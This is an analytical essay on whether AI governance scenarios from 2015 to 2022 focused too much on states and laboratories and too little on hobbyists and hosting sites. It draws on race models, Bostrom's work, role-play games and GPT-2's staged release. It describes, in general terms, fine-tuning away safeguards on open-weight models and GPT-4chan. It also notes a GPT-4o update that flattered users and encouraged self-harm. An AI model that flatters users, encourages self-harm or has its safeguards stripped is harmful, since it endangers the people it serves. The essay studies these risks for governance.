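# Did AI governance scenarios overrate states and underrate decentralized actors?

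## What is being compared, and how a scenario can be judged

A governance scenario is a structured account of how artificial intelligence (AI) and its control might develop. People write them to test plans, usually not to make predictions. Researchers and governments produced many scenarios between 2015 and 2023, and a large share centered on rival states and a few leading laboratories. Events up to December 2026 have also involved other actors, including hobbyists who alter published AI models at home and the websites where they share the results. Whether the scenarios gave states too much weight and these other actors too little depends on what publishing a model does, who counts as decentralized, and how a scenario can be wrong if it was not meant as a prediction.

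### Weights, safeguards and recall

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful responses. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it.

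The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service, such as a chat application. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). They still depend on someone with a very large budget to train it first.

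Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behavior. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is one kind of safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model refuse harmful use or lets a provider block it. Safeguards outside the model include filters that screen questions and answers, identity checks on customers, and staff who close abusive accounts.

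Publishing a model's weights weakens both kinds of safeguard. The outside filters work only if the person running the model switches them on, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The refusals are harder to remove, but further fine-tuning can do it. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training, so it keeps that knowledge after the refusals are gone. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that resistance to tampering can at best make the work laborious. In August 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI reported that it could defeat the protections of all 21 open-weight models it tested (University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). Users who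 fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose also sometimes weaken its safeguards without noticing.

Closed models have weaknesses too, since people keep finding prompts that get around their refusals, but a developer can withdraw a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company could not withdraw.

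In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, as reported in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Such copies can run on private machines, where the developer cannot see them, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible and emphasizes decisions made beforehand. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a weak one against people who are determined to find a copy.

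### Four classes of actor

States make laws, issue orders, fund research and control exports. Developers are the companies and laboratories that train models from scratch and choose how to release them. Intermediaries are businesses that others rely on to share or sell models, such as a hosting site or a payment company. Decentralized actors are individuals or loose communities who act on AI without direction from a state or large company.

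Intermediaries also affect who can use AI models, though they are easy to mistake for passive infrastructure. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied three of them: Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models; GitHub, a general site for software; and Civitai, a marketplace for image generators. They recall early predictions that only wealthy actors with their own data and computing power would deploy powerful machine learning. Public releases proved those predictions wrong, helped by sites that made models easy to download. Hugging Face also converts model files and has links built into the programs that people use to run models at home. For these reasons, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes it as close to an "obligatory passage point", a place that nearly everyone has to go through.

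Other writers sort the field differently. Özcan and colleagues put developers, investors and open-source communities into a single category, "Builders & Enablers". That suits advice about release policy, but it merges the groups whose influence is in dispute here. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses "intermediary" for groups that repackage other people's models, for instance by compressing them to fit ordinary computers. Three such groups accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads on Hugging Face. Under the definitions above, businesses that do this work for others are intermediaries and volunteers who do it are decentralized actors, though some groups will be hard to classify.

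### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario writer, unlike a forecaster, need not try to name a likely outcome. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, allows each scenario to have a low probability. EFRAG, a European body that drafts reporting standards for companies, states in its glossary that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

The standard example comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, its planners wrote several possible futures. In some, producer states restricted the supply of oil; in another, there was no crisis and growth continued. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption of that sort. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) retells the case and adds that the planners had concentrated on the producers' revenues and on supply, and had not written about a war, although a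 war set off the embargo. The exercise was still useful, even though the planners had identified the right actor and its power but not the trigger.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also collect the criteria planners usually use to judge scenarios. A scenario should be plausible, meaning it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It should also be internally consistent, be relevant to the decision at hand, and challenge what the organization already expects. The set should be differentiated, with scenarios that differ in structure rather than variations on one base case.

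*Anticipating Impacts* (2023) repeats a common division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen), explorative (what can happen) and normative (how to reach a chosen target). Only a predictive scenario can fail simply because events turned out differently. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote explorative scenarios in 2023. The introduction to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) says "They are not predictions", and GO-Science added that none of the five would describe the real future. For the revised version, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario was.

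Such reticence has a practical reason. Defense planners argue about the odds of a given war but prepare for it without waiting for agreement, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the research organization RAND. They pick cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly argues that under deep uncertainty, a government that prepares only for the most likely forecast has prepared for too little.

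A scenario that did not come true is not necessarily wrong. A team that writes five contrasting futures knows from the start that at least four of them will not happen as written. A scenario meant as a warning may also have failed to come true because people acted on it.

Scenarios can still be criticized, and people can still learn from comparing them with events. One way is to check whether a set of scenarios included what later happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues do this with sets generated automatically by their own software. Starting from relations among six countries on January 1, 2021, the software produced a set in which five of the 15 possible pairs went to war. The set included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. Another set, on the Suez Canal, included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not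 the factory stoppages of January 2024. This test is useful but lenient, because a longer list of futures scores better, and it doesn't check whether the scenarios identified who caused the event. A set of AI scenarios could include "dangerous models spread widely" and still leave planners with a mistaken idea of whom to watch.

### Three tests

**Prominence** is how large a place the writers gave each class of actor, measured by whether it appears at all, how much of the story it takes up, and how many scenarios in the set include it. These are easy to count, but the count must be corrected for what the writers left out on purpose. GO-Science kept new UK government policies out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them, and its 2023 text even calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The near absence of British policy is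 therefore not a judgment on British power. Likewise, a study of military rivalry will feature states heavily, however important its writers think hobbyists are.

**Causal power** is what an actor's choices change. The test is whether the ending changes when the actor is removed from the story. A criminal hacker may appear throughout a scenario without changing anything. Abdelwahed and colleagues sharpen this test with a formal model that separates events performed by an actor from "happenings", which nobody performs. In their version of the Shell case, the oil cartel imposes the embargo, but the cartel's break-up is a happening. Many AI scenarios may also treat diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to many others, as a happening. Such a scenario includes the danger but gives planners nobody to deter, persuade or assist. It also matters whether an actor in the story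 can prevent damage or only cause it.

**Timing** is when the writers expected an actor to matter. Some give dates, but more often they give the order in which they expect things to happen, which can also be checked. GO-Science's 2023 team thought a few large companies would probably dominate the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for the next few years, with more room for change later. The measure to watch is the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated it at less than a year. With a lag that short, a plan that gives regulators five years between a capability's appearance in the laboratory and its reaching the public fails, even if its writers named every actor correctly.

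Scenarios overrated states if they gave them more causal power than states had in actual events, so we have to ask the same questions of both the scenarios and the events. For events, prominence might be measured by download counts and timing by dates. Causal power is harder to measure because we have to judge what would have happened otherwise. A scenario can also do well on one of these three measures and badly on another, which an average would hide.

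### One chain of events, four answers

Suppose a company trains a capable language model and publishes the weights with its government's encouragement. Such encouragement is realistic, since Özcan and colleagues cite a 2025 statement by a senior White House adviser that suggested growing support for American leadership in open-weight AI. A hobbyist downloads the model, fine-tunes away its refusals and uploads the result to a hosting site. The site distributes it to thousands of people, and one of them uses it to do harm. Such altered models are common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original ones on Hugging Face.

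A similar case occurred in 2022, though no government was involved. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, took GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on that board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive first suggested that the model could stay up with more warnings and without the one-click features, but the staff later blocked access altogether. Hugging Face thus helped spread the model and later played the main part in containing it.

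We can judge how much each actor in the imagined chain matters by removing them one at a time. Without the company, or another like it, the hobbyist has nothing to alter. Without this hobbyist, someone else probably does the same work within days, so hobbyists matter as a class, but hardly any one of them is necessary. Without the hosting site, copies travel by other routes and reach fewer casual users. The government's encouragement is the hardest to assess, since the company might have published anyway. Counting every abstention as an exercise of power, as some would count the government's choice not to forbid publication, would make states powerful wherever they do nothing, and no scenario could ever overrate them.

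The verdict on a scenario that named only states and laboratories then depends on which steps count as decentralized.

| What makes a step decentralized | Steps that qualify | Verdict on the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No state or large company directs the person who takes it | Stripping the safeguards | Underrated decentralized actors at one step, and separately overlooked the host |
| The developer can no longer control it | Stripping, distribution | Underrated them for everything after release |
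| It belongs to the open-weight route and not to a closed service | Publication, stripping, distribution | Underrated them throughout |
| The capability itself came from outside states and large companies | None | Named the right actors |

The same ambiguity affects the statistics. Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit a download of an altered model either to the person who altered it or to the developer of the original. In their data, companies' share of downloads on Hugging Face fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users rose from 17 to 39 percent. Downloads also became less concentrated when credited to the original developers, with the share of developers outside the top twenty growing from 20 percent to more than half. However, downloads measure popularity, so a model that thousands of people download for harmless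 reasons counts for more in these figures than one that a single person uses to do damage.

The earlier definition of a decentralized actor matches the first row of the table because it depends on who directs the person acting. It is the narrowest definition that still gives such actors a role. It excludes the company that publishes and the site that hosts, although the hobbyist could do very little without them.

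## Scenarios of 2015 to 2022 that centered on rival states and leading laboratories

The rule for choosing scenarios should not depend on who acts in them, because selecting scenarios about great-power conflict would guarantee a focus on great powers. The seven texts below all appeared between 2015 and 2022 or report on games designed in those years. They concern the development and control of advanced, general-purpose AI as a whole, not one particular use of it. They also trace the consequences of somebody's choices, through mathematics, argument, a story or a game.

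The rule excludes a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI in which criminals and terrorists play a large part, so these seven look somewhat more state-centered than the literature as a whole. They are also not independent. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Allan Dafoe all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford. Armstrong also co-wrote the workshop report described below, and the designers of the role-play games rebuilt them at FHI in 2019 and 2020.

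### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest text, presents a short mathematical model. A journal published it in 2016, which places it within the period, and two of the later texts cite it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

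If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0 and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Cutting corners makes little difference to who wins when the maximum capability µ is large, because the teams usually differ so much in capability. When µ is close to zero, the winner depends on who takes more risks, and every team abandons all precautions.

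Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory may be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which is at s = µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

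With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, while five still run a risk of 60 percent.

Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so its safety level is the gap between the two divided by e. For µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

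| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk, which is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability, including their own. But extra teams can help if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. In most situations, Armstrong and colleagues favor mergers between teams, and they suggest building trust by sharing technologies or discoveries.

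The teams could be countries, companies or anything else that can build an AI, so the model does not give states a special role. But every actor in it is a competitor, with no regulators or users. The model also ends when the first AI appears, so it leaves out anyone who later copies the winning system and removes its precautions. If all capabilities are public, even an additional competitor makes no difference as long as it is well behind the second team.

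Publication could still raise the risk by helping the second team catch up. With e = 1 and public capabilities, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk. If the leader's published research narrows the gap to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 percent.

### Openness and the tightening of the race

People already had this worry by 2016, when OpenAI had just launched with "open" in its name. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a disagreement among safety researchers about how much AI developers should publish. Many people feared that secrecy would concentrate the power to build advanced AI in a few hands.

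The following year, Bostrom examined the question at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. His definition does not mention trained weights. Someone who receives only an algorithm must still pay to train a model, so this kind of openness mainly helps other developers.

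He expected openness to have good but small effects in the short term. Software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them would spread existing techniques faster, but much was already public. He was less sure about the medium term, because companies might invest less in research if they could not keep the profits, but would still have other reasons to do it, such as attracting talented researchers who want to publish. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but a rule forcing openness on everyone could speed it up or slow it down.

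Bostrom considered decentralized actors. He discussed volunteers who write open-source software, partly to show off their skill, and he listed terrorists and hackers among the people who might misuse AI. He thought publishing the code for autonomous weapons was undesirable. But he saw no general way to hold back dangerous research selectively, since basic techniques have so many uses. He also judged that faster progress would do more good than harm in the near term.

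He worried most about the period around the arrival of advanced AI, when openness about code and science could bring competitors so close together that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance. But openness also made it less likely that a small group would monopolize the benefits. He favored partial openness, in which outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. In his analysis, the public could act as a check on developers, but the decisive danger came from competition among the developers themselves.

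### Laboratories, great powers and a passive Congress

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) helped define the study of how societies should manage the transition to advanced AI. It introduces the field's central problem with a hypothetical case set one year in the future. A leading laboratory realizes that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas, possibly including cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. The laboratory, governments and the public then need to know how to build and deploy such a system safely, and how to keep companies and countries from racing.

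Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe, none of which begins with ordinary people getting hold of a dangerous model. Leaders could use AI to establish a lasting totalitarian regime. Great powers could go to war, perhaps because one feared that another was about to gain a decisive advantage. Someone could build a superhuman system whose goals conflict with human values, which he thought much more likely if laboratories and countries were racing. Finally, competition could force everyone to sacrifice what they value to keep up.

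However, Dafoe warned that his focus on extreme risks did not imply that they were the most important. He was writing for readers who already prioritized them. His agenda for studying AI politics also included publics and researchers, not only firms and governments. Hobbyists therefore play a small part at least as much because of the scope he chose as because of any judgment about their power.

The same caution applies to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 workshop held by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. In a survey, 72 percent of respondents had voted to devote the meeting to coordination, especially among the greatest powers. The workshop therefore used the United States and China as test cases, and its coordination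 scenarios covered governments, militaries and major private actors.

Even so, Duettmann and colleagues warned in this report that the nuclear analogy might fail. Nuclear weapons are so expensive that only governments can realistically build them, and satellites can spot the facilities. AI development, however, was becoming cheaper, researchers shared many models openly, and an inspector could not easily tell dangerous work from civilian work. Duettmann and colleagues thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that small-scale actors could acquire the resources to create AGI. They recommended measures against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. But they wrote no coordination scenario centered on small-scale actors.

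They also predicted that the main US federal decision-makers, including Congress, the White House and the courts, would largely ignore AGI, because Congress had been passing fewer laws for decades. Government action would depend on existing policies, such as military doctrine, and on the personal priorities of leaders in the executive branch. Meanwhile, researchers and companies could agree on safety norms, which states might later enforce. Although the report has "great powers" in its subtitle and featured states prominently, it gave them rather limited causal power, at least in the American case.

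### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Most of these texts explore possible futures, but the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo tried to describe the likely one in *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, posted as kokotajlod (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given while writing a history of 2023, and continued in this way to 2026. He said he knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. Years later he told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that each year had been his best guess, but that he had no confidence that every detail would come true.

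Companies are the main actors, building larger models and turning them into chatbots and assistants. Western governments are too gridlocked by polarized politics to do much. Ordinary users have more influence than in the other texts. When companies train chatbots to deny having feelings, users get around the restriction by inventing euphemisms and hypothetical questions. But they do this by talking to the chatbot, and the company still holds the model.

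Collier judged the story "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised it almost as highly but listed some errors. The expected wave of AI-generated propaganda did not arrive, and AI matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted. Kokotajlo also underrated how quickly one state would act. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but the story had put this in mid-2024.

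He later changed his mind about the users. The story had assumed that competition would push companies to loosen their restrictions, but in October 2023 he wrote that a handful of large companies would control the best models and could resist this pressure together. Smaller "uncensored" models would serve dissatisfied users, but they would always be worse, and most people would use the best model available. This argument is about the typical user and leaves open how much harm a minority can do with the second-best model, which depends on how far behind that model is.

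### The role-play games

The roles in a game can show which actors its designers considered necessary. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described two versions of a game that they had developed since 2017 and tested at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants.

The early version was free-form. Players chose their roles and could attempt any action, and a facilitator decided the results, sometimes using random numbers. A game usually lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. The roles that Avin and colleagues tried included government departments, companies, international bodies, universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They considered it an open question which organizations would matter, and mentioned criminals, artists and citizens among the people with a stake in AI. A player could have represented an open-source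 community, though their list of roles does not include one. One recorded game had only three players, who took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union.

The later, more structured version had eight fixed roles:

- the president and the defense chief of the United States
- the president and the defense minister of China
- the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet, Google's parent company
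- the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Tencent, a Chinese technology company

Each turn of the game, teams assigned AI researchers to projects, publicly or in secret, and rolled dice to see whether the projects succeeded. Nobody could play an open-source community. The designers chose the roles to study relations between the two leading AI powers and between states and their companies. They acknowledged that they had focused on powerful actors and given less attention to marginalized people and to forces that nobody directs.

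An online edition, *Intelligence Rising*, kept the division into two states and two companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually advanced faster than governments could respond, and governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. In almost all games, the facilitator offered the winning team the option to delay its most advanced AI for safety, and no team took it.

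Capabilities also spread in these games, mainly through theft. Players often stole model weights or secret algorithms from one another, so capabilities moved between powerful actors. The facilitator introduced start-ups outside the four teams only as shocks, so they were "happenings" in the earlier sense rather than actors.

The games are weak evidence about the real world. The lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game, and written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so governments were slow partly because of the rules. Players' refusal to delay is more informative, since they chose freely and many knew about AI safety.

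### Why the writers left others out

Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend including only a few actors in their game. They argue that training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, which few companies can afford, so those companies and the states that govern them are in a far stronger position than anyone else. Successful start-ups seemed to confirm this, since OpenAI had turned to Microsoft for support, and Anthropic to Alphabet and Amazon. The designers had also tried other roles in the early free-form games, but actors who could neither develop advanced AI nor govern its development had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome.

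That experiment resembles the removal test for causal power. But the facilitator decided what each action achieved, so the result depends on the facilitator's view of who matters. It also depends on what counts as the ending. *Intelligence Rising* builds toward "radically transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. A group that modifies last year's model is unlikely to affect that outcome, but it may still do serious damage before then.

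The argument from cost is sound for the first developer of a frontier model, but it does not cover the people who download the weights afterward. By 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They admitted that small start-ups were producing some of the best AI products, and that they had found it hard to represent companies that promoted open models, such as Meta and the French firm Mistral. They also warned that powerful actors could increase risk by open-sourcing advanced technology. Both remarks concern the companies that publish models rather than the people who download and alter them.

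Most of the texts do leave room for openness, then, but they usually treat it as a developer's decision that affects rival developers.

| Text | Main actors | Who was expected to restrain whom | Place given to open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Competing teams of any kind | Teams restrain one another through trust, mergers and agreements | Sharing discoveries may build trust; nothing happens after the first AI |
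| Bostrom | AI developers | Outsiders supervise developers' plans and goals | Central, but defined as code and research; may tighten the race |
| Dafoe | Leading laboratories and governments | New norms and institutions restrain companies and countries | No part in the opening hypothetical case |
| Duettmann and colleagues | The United States, China and major companies | Researchers and companies set norms, which states may later enforce | Spreads capability to many actors; some work needs a risk check before publication |
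| Kokotajlo | AI companies and their users | Companies restrict chatbots, users get around the restrictions, and governments do little | Competition loosens restrictions on company chatbots |
| Avin and colleagues, structured game | The United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent | The four teams restrain one another through agreements | Teams choose between public and secret research |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Two states and two companies | States restrain companies through partnerships or nationalization, and one another through treaties | A risky act by powerful developers; companies with open models proved hard to represent |

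## The 2018 malicious-use forecast and the staged release of GPT-2

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which fell outside the selection rule above, is the strongest evidence that researchers foresaw the role of small actors. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors wrote it after a 2017 workshop at Oxford. They examined how people could deliberately harm others with AI techniques that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

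Avin also helped to design the role-play games, and Dafoe, another co-author, wrote the research agenda on laboratories and great powers. These researchers therefore knew about the threat from criminals and terrorists when they emphasized states in the games and the agenda. They had divided the subject, deliberately leaving races between developers out of the 2018 report and giving small groups little space in the work on races.

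### Three changes and four stories

Brundage and colleagues started from features of AI that would help an attacker. A trained system can do some tasks faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies. Attackers can stay anonymous and avoid facing their victims. Software also spreads easily, and researchers were already reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks.

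From these features they derived three changes, unless defenses improved:

- **Existing threats would grow.** In spear phishing, a criminal poses as someone the victim knows and writes a message tailored to that victim. This takes skilled labor, so criminals save it for valuable targets. If software did the research and writing, more people could attempt it, they could do it more often, and ordinary people would become worth attacking.
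- **New threats would appear.** AI could do things that no human attacker can, such as imitating anyone's voice or steering every drone in a swarm. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. Changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign, for example, might make a self-driving car misread it.
- **The typical attack would change.** Attacks would be more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace, and would more often exploit flaws in AI systems.

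Four short stories illustrate the dangers. In one, an AI system studies the online profile of a woman who manages a security robot and targets her with an advertisement for a model train brochure. When she opens the brochure, it steals her password for resale. In another, criminals in eastern Europe adopt bug-finding methods that big companies had used for defense. Their ransomware, WannaLaugh, forces tens of millions of people to pay 300 euros each to recover their data. In the third, an unknown attacker buys a cleaning robot for cash, hides a bomb in it and kills a finance minister. The danger comes from a state only in the fourth story, in which police come for a man at work because software has flagged his planned protest as a threat.

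Small attackers pass the removal test in the first three stories, since nothing happens without them. But they have no power to prevent harm. Countermeasures sent through operating systems and browsers stop WannaLaugh but ruin millions more devices. Brundage and colleagues expected big technology companies to protect most people, much as Google's spam filter does, and governments to catch more criminals with AI's help. The WannaLaugh story also gives a rough timescale for diffusion, since its criminals get the new methods "after a year or two".

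### Proposals on publication

AI researchers usually published all their findings. Brundage and colleagues valued this openness but asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some results. They proposed studying several alternatives, including assessing the risks before publishing in especially sensitive areas. Developers could also share some results only with organizations that met security and ethics standards. Under "central access licensing", customers would use a capability only through the provider's service, as they now use closed models.

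They offered these ideas as questions. They asked how central access could last as computing power became cheaper and expertise spread, and warned companies not to present commercial secrecy as caution. They also noted that attackers might want to build on the large trained systems in companies' data centers. But nobody in the four stories downloads a published model and alters it, which later became the usual way for hobbyists to get a model without safeguards.

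### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom took the fear of small actors much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the alternative history, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. The physicist who discovers this wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he has to explain the danger, which spreads the secret. A government ban also fails to contain the secret, because students work out what the ban is meant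 to hide, foreign scientists make the same discovery, and some opponent of the ban may publish the secret to show that bans are useless.

Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but in a large enough population someone does. If each person able to do it has an independent probability p of trying, the chance that at least one of N such people tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises as more people gain the ability, even if nobody becomes more malicious. For illustration, if p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent with 100 able people, 63 percent with 10,000, and nearly 100 percent with 100,000.

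The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technology keeps developing, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

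- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems of coordination.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees little promise in halting technology or changing everybody's motives, which leaves far stronger policing and global governance. He argues that a general defense against cheap weapons of mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases set up before the weapon exists. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. This resembles central access to AI, where people use a model through its provider instead of running their own copy.

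States are the source of danger in another of Bostrom's vulnerabilities, which arises when powerful countries gain by striking first. But when many actors have destructive power, his remedy is a much stronger state.

The main objection is that nobody has shown that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that people often warn of this trend with guns, poisons, germs or hacking, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of them. He also worries that planning around extreme and very unlikely cases produces bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law.

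This objection weakens the case for the policy more than it weakens the hypothesis. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and a black ball could appear without any earlier trend. But a government that builds worldwide surveillance does harm immediately, whether or not a black ball exists. The surveillance could also support the lasting totalitarian regime that Dafoe had listed among his catastrophes. It would therefore be useful to have evidence about which capabilities are really spreading, and how much harm people do with them, before anyone adopts the strongest remedy.

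### Nine months of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI had a chance to try restraint in publishing. Its new language model, GPT-2, had learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given theme. But OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on February 14. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, three of its seven authors, had also co-written the 2018 report. OpenAI released a small version of the model but withheld the full model, training data and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other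 researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organizations could do so at first, and to give people more time to discuss the consequences.

A day after the decision, Howard (2019) described academics' reaction as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Critics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Others supported OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, for example, defended weighing a model's impact and potential misuse before releasing it.

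In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release, under which it would publish progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and study the effects between releases. Researchers at Cornell University tested how credible readers found news stories generated by the three largest versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
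| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI also gave four research organizations early access to the larger versions, partly under a legal agreement, much as the 2018 report had suggested. One partner, a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. By 2019, then, researchers had documented the possibility that extremists might fine-tune a published model, although GPT-2 had no trained refusals for them to remove.

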